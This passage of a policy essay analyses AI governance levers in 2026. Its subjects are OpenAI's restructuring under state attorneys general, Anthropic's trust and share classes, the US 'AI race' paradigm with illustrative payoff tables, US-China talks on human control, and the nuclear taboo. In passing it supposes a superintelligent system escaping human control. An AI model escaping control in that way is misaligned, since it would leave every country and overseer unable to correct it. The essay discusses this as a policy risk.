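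But the content of the laws also affected who got control. The Senate almost unanimously rejected an override that included no safety rules, and a year later a Democrat put her name to one that included some. Content had even more influence in Europe. The EU's institutions kept their power but postponed their own law, on the grounds that it depended on standards that did not yet exist, which was a weakness in its design.

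The case for control would be much weaker if companies turned out to publish and report the same things in 2026 as they would have without SB 53, and if Congress would have written the same bills without state laws to copy. The 99–1 vote would then have protected very little. The case would also be weaker if Congress passed something as strong as the SAFE AI Act in exchange for an override. The country would lose three or four mild state laws, and a regulator would gain the power to stop a dangerous model. On the arithmetic above, that trade is worth making, provided the regulator can tighten its rules without going back to Congress and the override ends if the regulator doesn't do its job.

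## Company purpose: OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's trust

Frontier AI laws let each company write its own safety framework and rewrite it later, so their effect depends heavily on what the company is trying to achieve. Meadows ranks a system's goal third on her list of leverage points, above its rules, because people adjust everything lower on the list to serve the goal. A company that mainly wants to grow will look for the cheapest way to satisfy a safety law, while one that mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe may do more than the law requires.

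Meadows would judge a company's goal by its behaviour rather than its mission statement. Her example in *Thinking in Systems* is a government that professes to care about the environment but spends little money or effort on it, so protecting the environment isn't really its goal. She also doubted that companies know their own goals. She thought their real aim was to grow and control more of the world around them, and that profit, which most would name as their purpose, was only a condition for staying in business.

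OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote a different aim into their legal structures, and both gave people other than investors the power to choose directors.

### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015, so it had no shareholders to satisfy. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its main duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a safety-minded rival came close to building *artificial general intelligence* (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and start helping it, which it has never done.

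Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a company controlled by its nonprofit and sold stakes with capped returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. The cap would cost these investors money only if their stakes grew more than a hundredfold, so it was easy to accept in 2019. As OpenAI succeeded, the cap became more expensive for investors, and they wanted it removed.

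By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied the cloud computing used to train its models. Employees also held stakes in the company. Nearly everyone whose cooperation OpenAI needed now stood to gain from its growth, while the nonprofit's board was still supposed to put humanity first.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The law supported the board, because its directors had no duty to maximise returns. But employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft offered jobs to those who left, which made resigning much less risky. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to resign, according to Fortune (2026). Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had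 removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, 2026).

OpenAI's directors had every legal power they needed, but they could not make the staff stay. If the employees had moved to Microsoft, the board would have controlled an almost empty company, and Microsoft would have continued the same work without a nonprofit overseeing it.

It is less clear that the staff chose money over the mission. Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for Altman's dismissal, but an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The board explained little at the time. Many employees may sincerely have thought that he was good for the mission, and it's hard to separate that belief from the value of their shares.

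### The attorneys general step in

OpenAI's next plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Investors pushed hard for a restructuring. Half of a planned $40 billion investment led by SoftBank depended on it and on removing the profit cap. OpenAI also needed the consent of Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, which gave Microsoft strong bargaining power.

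However, a charity's assets must serve its stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce this rule in the United States. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states could challenge the plan in court. They objected, and OpenAI had to negotiate before it completed the restructuring in October 2025.

The commercial business became a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company.

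Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* lists further conditions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce risks or halt the release of a model, and the nonprofit can access the company's models, staff and advanced research. Its directors must report to the attorneys general twice a year, and senior people from the company must report to them quarterly. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before restricting the nonprofit's rights. If it breaks the conditions, the attorneys general can go to court.

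In return, investors got the cap on their profits removed. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received all further profit once every investor had reached the cap. It now owns 26 per cent of the company, so it gets about 26 per cent of that profit. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27 per cent, and Fortune (2025) reports that it also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until experts verify that AGI exists, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as cloud supplier, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services.

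Critics disagreed about how much the attorneys general had saved. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the coalition Not For Private Gain, counts 20 concessions and calls the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. The coalition thought the most important concession required the company's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders in safety and security decisions. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

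Weissman's objection fairly describes OpenAI's past. But if the nonprofit's board defies its own staff and investors now, it can point to written conditions that a state is willing to enforce, which it could not do in 2023.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI today

When OpenAI assesses a new model, a group of employees reviews the risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

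Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are supposed to restrain a business they help to run. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The conditions required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors with no seat on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is one. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, appears to be the other, although he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

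The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release. Perhaps it has never needed to, or perhaps the threat alone changes what the company proposes. Aprill says outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI is governed, because it has to publish so little. If the committee did halt a release, it would probably meet less resistance than the board did in 2023, since employees would keep their chief executive and most of the value of their shares. Maintaining a long halt while rivals gained customers would be much harder.

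### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the beginning, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. That status gives its directors room to refuse a profitable deal. The Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that its directors had a duty to accept, even if they thought he would be bad for public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on public debate.

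Delaware law allows directors to consider the public, but the public cannot make them do so. Only shareholders can sue a company for failing to balance its purpose against profit, and they need a stake of at least 2 per cent or, in a listed company, $2 million if that is less. Because Anthropic is not a charity, the attorneys general lack the power over it that they had over OpenAI.

Anthropic's main safeguard is therefore its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how a special class of share lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors. Anthropic tied the increases to dates and to how much money it had raised, and the Trust can now fill four of the seven board seats.

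The Trust has held a working majority only briefly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that directors appointed by the Trust now formed a majority. One of them resigned a month later, as Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes, which left three Trust appointees and three other directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei has the deciding vote if the board splits evenly, until the Trust fills the seat. The seat was still empty at the end of October.

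Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed for investors in October, sets out five classes of share. The table also draws on Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes, however many shares exist | Yes |
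| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Unlike most share offerings, Anthropic's moved power away from outside investors. Before it, preferred shareholders elected one director. Now the founders use a single Class F share to fill the three seats that the Trust doesn't. Dario Amodei had only about 2 per cent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so the founders could not have kept control with ordinary shares. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share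 disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

The offering formally preserved the Trust's four seats but weakened its control over one of them. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for one designated seat and put the matter to a vote of employees. The same applies if the Trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The Trust and the founders can therefore each be sure of three seats, and in a serious dispute the employees could decide who fills the seventh. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

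Employees own shares whose value depends on the company's growth, and this pressure helped to defeat OpenAI's board. Anthropic's staff might vote differently, since many joined because of its reputation for safety. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which should weaken their motive to put profit first. But each founder owned about 240 million shares, worth $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and the fifth they plan to keep would still be worth $4 billion.

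Suppliers have almost no votes in Anthropic, but they affect what it must do to survive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, so Anthropic has to grow quickly to pay for what it has ordered. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), an article written with a bot, reports that two suppliers also bought shares in the offering. Google paid about $10 billion, and Broadcom, which supplies equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, paid about $1 billion.

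It's unclear exactly what the Trust could do about this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported shortly before the filing that the Trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. They mostly act through the directors they choose. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker he had seen nothing in the prospectus that required executives to consult even the board about releasing a dangerous model.

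So the choice of trustees matters a great deal. The Trust's current members are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Christiano, one of the first trustees, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation instead. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If its members can't tell when a model is dangerous, they will depend on the company's executives to warn them.

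### What would count as evidence

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". Costly acts are the right evidence to look for, but only when a company gives up more than an ordinary business would to protect its reputation, since any sensible business would delay a model that was likely to embarrass it.

Both companies have delayed launches. In 2022 Anthropic had a working chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model with freely downloadable weights to run more safety tests. Such delays now cost more. If a new model raised Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, launching it a month late would cost about $560 million. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period has no such cost because the company can sell the model immediately. OpenAI's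 training pauses this year followed incidents that would have worried any company.

Anthropic has a better record than OpenAI of turning down revenue. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, a decision it said cost several hundred million dollars. In February 2026 it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, risking a contract worth up to $200 million and other government business. The second refusal is stronger evidence of a public purpose, because the first also kept the models away from competitors who might copy them.

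In the clearest test of safety spending, OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. But it dissolved the team within a year, and former employees told reporters that the team never received the computing power. Anthropic has put about 5 per cent of its shares, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund, but the money may go to causes that do nothing to make Anthropic's own models safer.

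Other evidence points towards growth as the goal. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless its safety measures were already adequate, arguing that stopping alone would not help. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing similarly, as evidence that Anthropic won't slow its development significantly unless the rest of the industry does, and that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so the filing is probably a more reliable account of Anthropic's plans than an essay about its values. But a filing also has to warn of everything that could hurt the business, so it may make the company sound more desperate to keep up than it is.

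Comparisons with companies that have no such purpose are inconclusive. When Wang, Huang and colleagues checked 16 companies against their White House commitments, OpenAI came first. But IBM, an ordinary corporation, scored far above average in the latest transparency index.

None of the costly acts is known to have come from the Trust, OpenAI's nonprofit or a purpose clause. Anthropic held back its chatbot before the Trust existed, and its executives announced the later refusals themselves. Those decisions are evidence that leaders' convictions can change what a company does. It is still unknown whether the legal structure would make leaders act against their judgement.

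### Weak lever, or the wrong lever?

One way to read this history is that goals have little leverage unless somebody has the power to enforce them. OpenAI's board failed to defend the company's mission on its own in 2023, but two states partly succeeded in 2025. The mission's wording barely changed between those dates, but in 2025 OpenAI needed the states' permission to restructure, which no employee or investor could give instead.

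Fortune's comparison with Ben & Jerry's fits this reading. The ice-cream maker had an independent board that its owner, Unilever, could not easily remove. When Ben & Jerry's decided in 2021 to stop sales in Israeli settlements, seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. The purpose therefore had real and expensive effects, but Unilever then got around it by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream.

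Meadows's defenders could answer that nobody in these cases changed the system's goal. OpenAI's founders wrote a mission, but once the organisation needed billions of dollars, it pursued growth whenever the two conflicted. On this reading, the failures aren't evidence about the power of goals, because a charter's wording is not the system's goal and has much less influence. This reply is consistent with her definition, but it could explain away any failure, since her defenders can say the goal never really changed whenever a new purpose doesn't alter behaviour. To avoid this circular reasoning, someone has to name in advance an act that would show the goal had changed and that the company or its founders would resist, such as OpenAI's committee halting a profitable model or the Trust seating a director whom the founders oppose.

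The reading about wording fits OpenAI's general direction since 2019, and the reading about enforcement explains the main exception. Together they suggest that a charter putting public benefit above profit belongs below third place on Meadows's list, because it works like a rule and rules depend on enforcement. The goal itself seems to be set by whoever can supply or withdraw staff, money and computing power, and by the few leaders whose convictions the company has so far been willing to make sacrifices for.

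Better wording is therefore a poor thing for campaigners to ask for. The coalition against OpenAI's first plan did well because it appealed to officials who already had the power to stop the plan. A comparable request at Anthropic would be to publish the Trust's full terms and give a public official the right to sue if the company abandons its purpose. Anthropic's founders could agree to publish the terms without anyone's help, but giving an official the right to sue would need a change in Delaware law, which would probably be easier to win before a dispute than during one.

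## The belief that AI is a race

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, but they set out to build it. They believed that somebody was going to build it, that whoever did so first would gain enormous power, and that careful people should therefore hurry. Many officials in Washington now apply the same reasoning to countries. They believe that the first country to reach advanced AI will gain a decisive advantage, so slowing down would mean losing the race.

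The belief that AI is a race is a paradigm in Meadows's sense, because people who hold it rarely argue for it and use it to judge everything else. An official who thinks AI is a race will ask whether a proposed safety rule slows the country down, but may never ask whether there is a race. That is why Meadows ranked paradigms above goals and rules.

### From beating Google to beating China

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. The people who later left OpenAI to found Anthropic reasoned similarly. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models describes the company as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to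 leave the frontier to others.

Although each decision made some sense by itself, together they added two of the strongest competitors to the race the founders feared, which gave everyone else more reason to hurry. The belief in a race therefore works as a reinforcing loop and partly makes itself true.

The national version of the belief became prominent in 2024. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei argued that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries. Export controls are the most concrete result of this thinking. Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI first (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

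The Trump administration then made the race official policy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces with comments, opens by declaring "a race to achieve global dominance" and promises to remove regulation that holds companies back. In the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, Trump wrote, "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (full text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). The legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 also aimed at "global AI dominance", according to the law firm Reed Smith. According to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, the framework's underlying goal is to override state regulation.

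In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and shows that companies use it as readily as politicians do. OpenAI warned the government in March 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI also used the race to argue against limits on training with copyrighted material. Legislators should be a little wary of the argument because it can be used equally well against copyright law and safety testing.

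### What has to be true for racing to make sense

The belief that AI is a race combines several claims. It holds that being first brings a decisive advantage, that the lead will last long enough to use, that the rival is racing too, and that losing to that rival would be bad enough to justify taking more risk with the technology. A person can accept some of these claims without the rest.

Abiri disputes the claim about lasting leads, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains only a few months' advantage. This is a good objection to deregulation today, but it is weaker if AI starts to improve itself. By the estimates used earlier for chips and time horizons, China is about eight months behind, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every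 3.6 months. The leading country's models could then handle tasks nearly five times as long (2^(8/3.6) ≈ 4.7). Even that lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the fullest case for racing that takes safety seriously. In 2024 he argued that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" some of it to spend extra time on safety when it mattered most. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that China might attack rather than wait to be overtaken, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. They add that the plan needs a government that would use its lead for safety, and find that the Trump administration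 has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would share human aims.

A small calculation, using invented numbers and an American's point of view, shows which of these disagreements matter most. America building superintelligence first and keeping control of it is worth 1, humanity losing control is worth 0, and China building it first and keeping control is worth *v*, which is between 0 and 1. If both countries race, America has an 80 per cent chance of being first, and whichever country is first has a 20 per cent chance of losing control. If America slows down alone, its own risk of losing control falls to 10 per cent, but its chance of being first falls to 50 per cent. If both slow down, both face the 10 per cent risk and America keeps its 80 per cent chance of being first.

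| Policy | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 × *v* | 0.64 + 0.16*v* |
| America slows alone | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × *v* | 0.45 + 0.40*v* |
| Both slow | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 × *v* | 0.72 + 0.18*v* |

Racing beats slowing alone unless *v* is above about 0.79, so people who dread a Chinese victory have reason to refuse to slow down alone. But slowing together beats racing whatever *v* is. Even somebody who thinks a Chinese victory is as bad as losing control (*v* = 0) should prefer a joint limit, unless the chance that China secretly breaks it is above about 30 per cent. If China broke it, the United States would in effect be slowing alone. At a 30 per cent chance of that, the joint limit is worth 0.72 − 0.27 × 0.3, or about 0.64, the same as racing. With these numbers, the argument for racing depends less on how bad China's government is than on whether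 anyone can verify a deal.

The case for racing also depends on whether China is racing. If it isn't, America could slow down alone and still win 80 per cent of the time, and slowing down would be better than racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a related argument, that the real race is between mostly American companies.

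Some evidence does point to a race. The same work cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan of investment and Beijing's instruction to its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Chinese state media and commentators also talk about a race. Asia Times reported in July 2026 that they thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. China clearly wants to be strong in AI, which is different from sprinting to superintelligence whatever the consequences. But a government that constantly hears that its rival is sprinting may well start to do the same.

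### Two other pictures of AI

By contrast, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity or the internet. They expect large effects, but they separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from the slow process in which people and organisations change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and routines. If AI is similar, no country wins by reaching a threshold first. The benefits go to whoever uses the technology well, and people have time to correct mistakes.

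Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour *resilience*, meaning defences such as better cybersecurity that limit harm wherever it comes from, along with rules for particular uses. They oppose restricting who may have powerful AI because they think it would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. The AI Action Plan itself includes part of their diagnosis, that the bottleneck is slow adoption in large organisations and not necessarily a lack of good models.

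This view seems more convincing for the economy as a whole than for the AI companies themselves. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around AI, but OpenAI's researchers hand work to a new model almost as soon as it exists. If the dangerous feedback loop runs within a few companies, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection.

The third picture is a danger that all countries share. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On this view, a superintelligent system that escapes human control is as bad for the country that built it as for its rival, so both have an interest in preventing it. Rendall and colleagues review proposals for joint limits on development, an international agency and a single shared research project, and admit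 that these face the same obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. Lifland and colleagues set out an ambitious international plan in *AI 2040: Plan A*, but now think it may be better to start with American rules and extend them abroad.

Each belief implies a different ranking of the levers. The entries below are inferences from the logic of each belief, and individual supporters would dispute some of them.

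| Lever | If AI is a race | If AI is a normal technology | If AI is a shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Among the best, since they hold the rival back | Weak, since advantage comes from using AI well | Mixed: they gain time but make a joint limit harder to reach |
| Speed limits on AI research | Harmful unless the rival slows down too | Largely unnecessary | Among the best, especially by agreement |
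| Compute thresholds | A burden on the leader | Weak, since harm depends on how people use a model | Useful for deciding whom to inspect |
| Outside evaluators | Useful if they find sabotage or theft | Useful if they measure real harms | Essential, since nobody can verify a limit without them |
| Rules for particular uses, such as medicine or lending | A drag on adoption | Among the best | Worthwhile, but beside the main point |

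Speed limits show the problem most clearly, because they are among the best measures, among the worst or almost irrelevant, depending on what kind of technology AI is. Two people could agree on every fact in the earlier sections on thresholds, chips and laws and still rank those levers in opposite orders. This supports Meadows's claim that paradigms rank above other levers, at least in people's reasoning. It also means no one can rank AI levers without first taking a position on what AI is.

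### Autumn 2026

The belief that AI is a race came under more pressure in autumn 2026 than ever before. On 12 September Amodei, who two years earlier had argued that democracies should hold a clear lead in AI, called on the industry to slow down, and Musk and Altman publicly agreed. Employees of the leading companies had already signed their open letter. Trump responded the next day. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that he and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

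Yet the U.S. and Chinese governments were already talking about AI. In May they agreed to hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the dialogue took place in September, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, China's account of the talks called for AI to stay "always under human control" and for joint efforts to prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). At the end of the visit, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that there were no major breakthroughs.

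After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" in one half of a sentence and "major military actions" in the other. These promises are very different, because a drone choosing a target is a military decision but perhaps not a major action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

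Britain's language was stronger. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks is still a proposal.

Conduct changed much less. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to chips. Bessent told reporters that competition would not affect the military agreement and that American companies still had to keep their lead. When the White House announced an accord with the AI industry in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The same day, Trump ordered the government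 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House (2026), in *Fact Sheet*). The government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it."

A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons also requires little sacrifice from either side, since no general wants a machine to start a war without orders. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding extends an old one. A government would give better evidence of a changed belief by making a larger concession, such as limiting its own companies or admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres. Neither government has offered to do so. The incident channel comes closest, because it could oblige a government to admit an embarrassing failure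 to its rival, but it will count as conduct only once someone uses it.

American conduct never fitted the race belief perfectly either. Rendall and colleagues point to the decision to sell H200 chips to China, a strange choice for a government that thinks the winner takes everything. Officials seem to apply the belief more firmly when arguing against regulation than when it would cost an American company sales.

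Polls show that the public accepts both sides of the argument, so politicians can cite them in support of either. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, but about as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

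### Why nobody can easily test a change of belief

Events can change beliefs, as well as the other way round. Lori Trahan, for example, came to support a federal AI bill because of Mythos's hacking abilities. If Washington accepts a joint limit in 2028, campaigners will say that they changed the paradigm, but a frightening accident might have changed both opinion and policy, and the campaign might have added nothing.

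Abiri thinks the race argument persists because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. If he is right, the belief is more an excuse than a cause, and refuting it would only lead the people who use it to look for a better excuse.

The Senate's July 2025 vote on a moratorium on state AI laws gives some evidence that a paradigm, in this case the belief that AI is a race, can dominate speeches without deciding votes. Supporters of the moratorium argued that the United States would otherwise lose to China, and the race belief was then close to its height. The Hill reported that month that even outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race. The Senate still rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. Many senators presumably believed in the race but cared about other things too.

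The historical record is also biased, because historians are more likely to study movements that succeeded. Most failed campaigns leave few records. Imagine 100 campaigns to change a society's basic beliefs, of which 4 succeed. Historians study all 4 successes and 4 of the 96 failures. A reader of those histories would conclude that such campaigns succeed half the time, when the true rate is 4 per cent. Meadows's own examples of powerful paradigms, such as the Egyptian belief in an afterlife, have a similar weakness, because they show that beliefs and conduct go together but not that a reformer could have changed either.

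### The nuclear taboo

The best-documented comparison is probably the norm against using nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald asked why the United States used no nuclear weapons in Korea, in Vietnam or in the Gulf War of 1991, against enemies that had none. Fear of nuclear retaliation by those enemies is a poor explanation. She found from government records that officials increasingly treated such weapons as unacceptable in principle. Some of her most persuasive evidence comes from people who resented the norm. Minutes of a March 1953 meeting show President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreeing that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, which implies that it already constrained them.

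Sceptics reply that the weapons were often of little military use, and that leaders worried about setting a precedent or provoking the Soviet Union. Experiments on public opinion also suggest that the taboo is shallow. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory in a fictional scenario. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to work, and about half did when it was twice as likely to work. Presidents and generals make these decisions and may hold the norm more firmly than the public does, so the experiment doesn't refute Tannenwald. But it suggests that military usefulness explains a good part of the restraint.

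Even on Tannenwald's account, the change of belief was narrow. The superpowers kept racing to build nuclear weapons while the taboo on using them grew, and the world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. The 2026 statements on human control are much more like that taboo than like arms control. They might one day prevent a machine from launching an attack, which would be valuable, and still do nothing to slow the development of more powerful AI.

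The taboo also grew out of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which showed everybody what the weapons did. Changing beliefs about superintelligence before a disaster is harder.

### Planning under several beliefs

Meadows's highest leverage point is the ability to hold no paradigm as final. People who don't know which picture of AI is right can also use this as a practical rule, by looking for measures that help under several of those pictures.

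Protecting model weights from theft preserves a lead if AI is a race, keeps dangerous systems away from reckless actors if AI is a shared danger, and is ordinary good security if AI is a normal technology. Research on how to verify limits is also useful under each of these views, since it makes a deal possible without committing anyone to sign it. Rendall and colleagues argue for sharing solutions to safety problems even with rivals, because no country gains when another loses control of its AI. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is flawed because methods that make an AI reliably follow instructions also make it more useful to an army, while a lock on a warhead doesn't make it more destructive.

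The rule can also steer people towards timid measures. Suppose better security is worth 1 under each of the three beliefs, while a strict speed limit is worth 6 if AI is a shared danger, 0 if it is a normal technology and −1 if it is a race. Someone who considers the three beliefs equally likely should prefer the speed limit, because its average value is (6 + 0 − 1)/3 ≈ 1.7, compared with 1 for security, even though it does harm under one belief and nothing under another.

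But people who hold different beliefs also have to vote for it. If security has a 60 per cent chance of becoming law, because all three camps can support it, and the speed limit has a 20 per cent chance, their expected values are 0.6 and about 0.33, so security ranks higher. A campaigner can pursue a measure like this now, without first changing anyone's view of AI.

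## What expert panels say when asked to rank measures

The comparison between better security and a strict speed limit used invented values, as do most calculations that compare AI measures. Several groups of researchers have instead asked people who work on AI risk which measures they expect to help. Some groups ran a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds.

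### How a Delphi study works

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer ran the first Delphi study in 1951 at RAND, an American research institute. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 in the first round and from 167 to 360 by the fifth.

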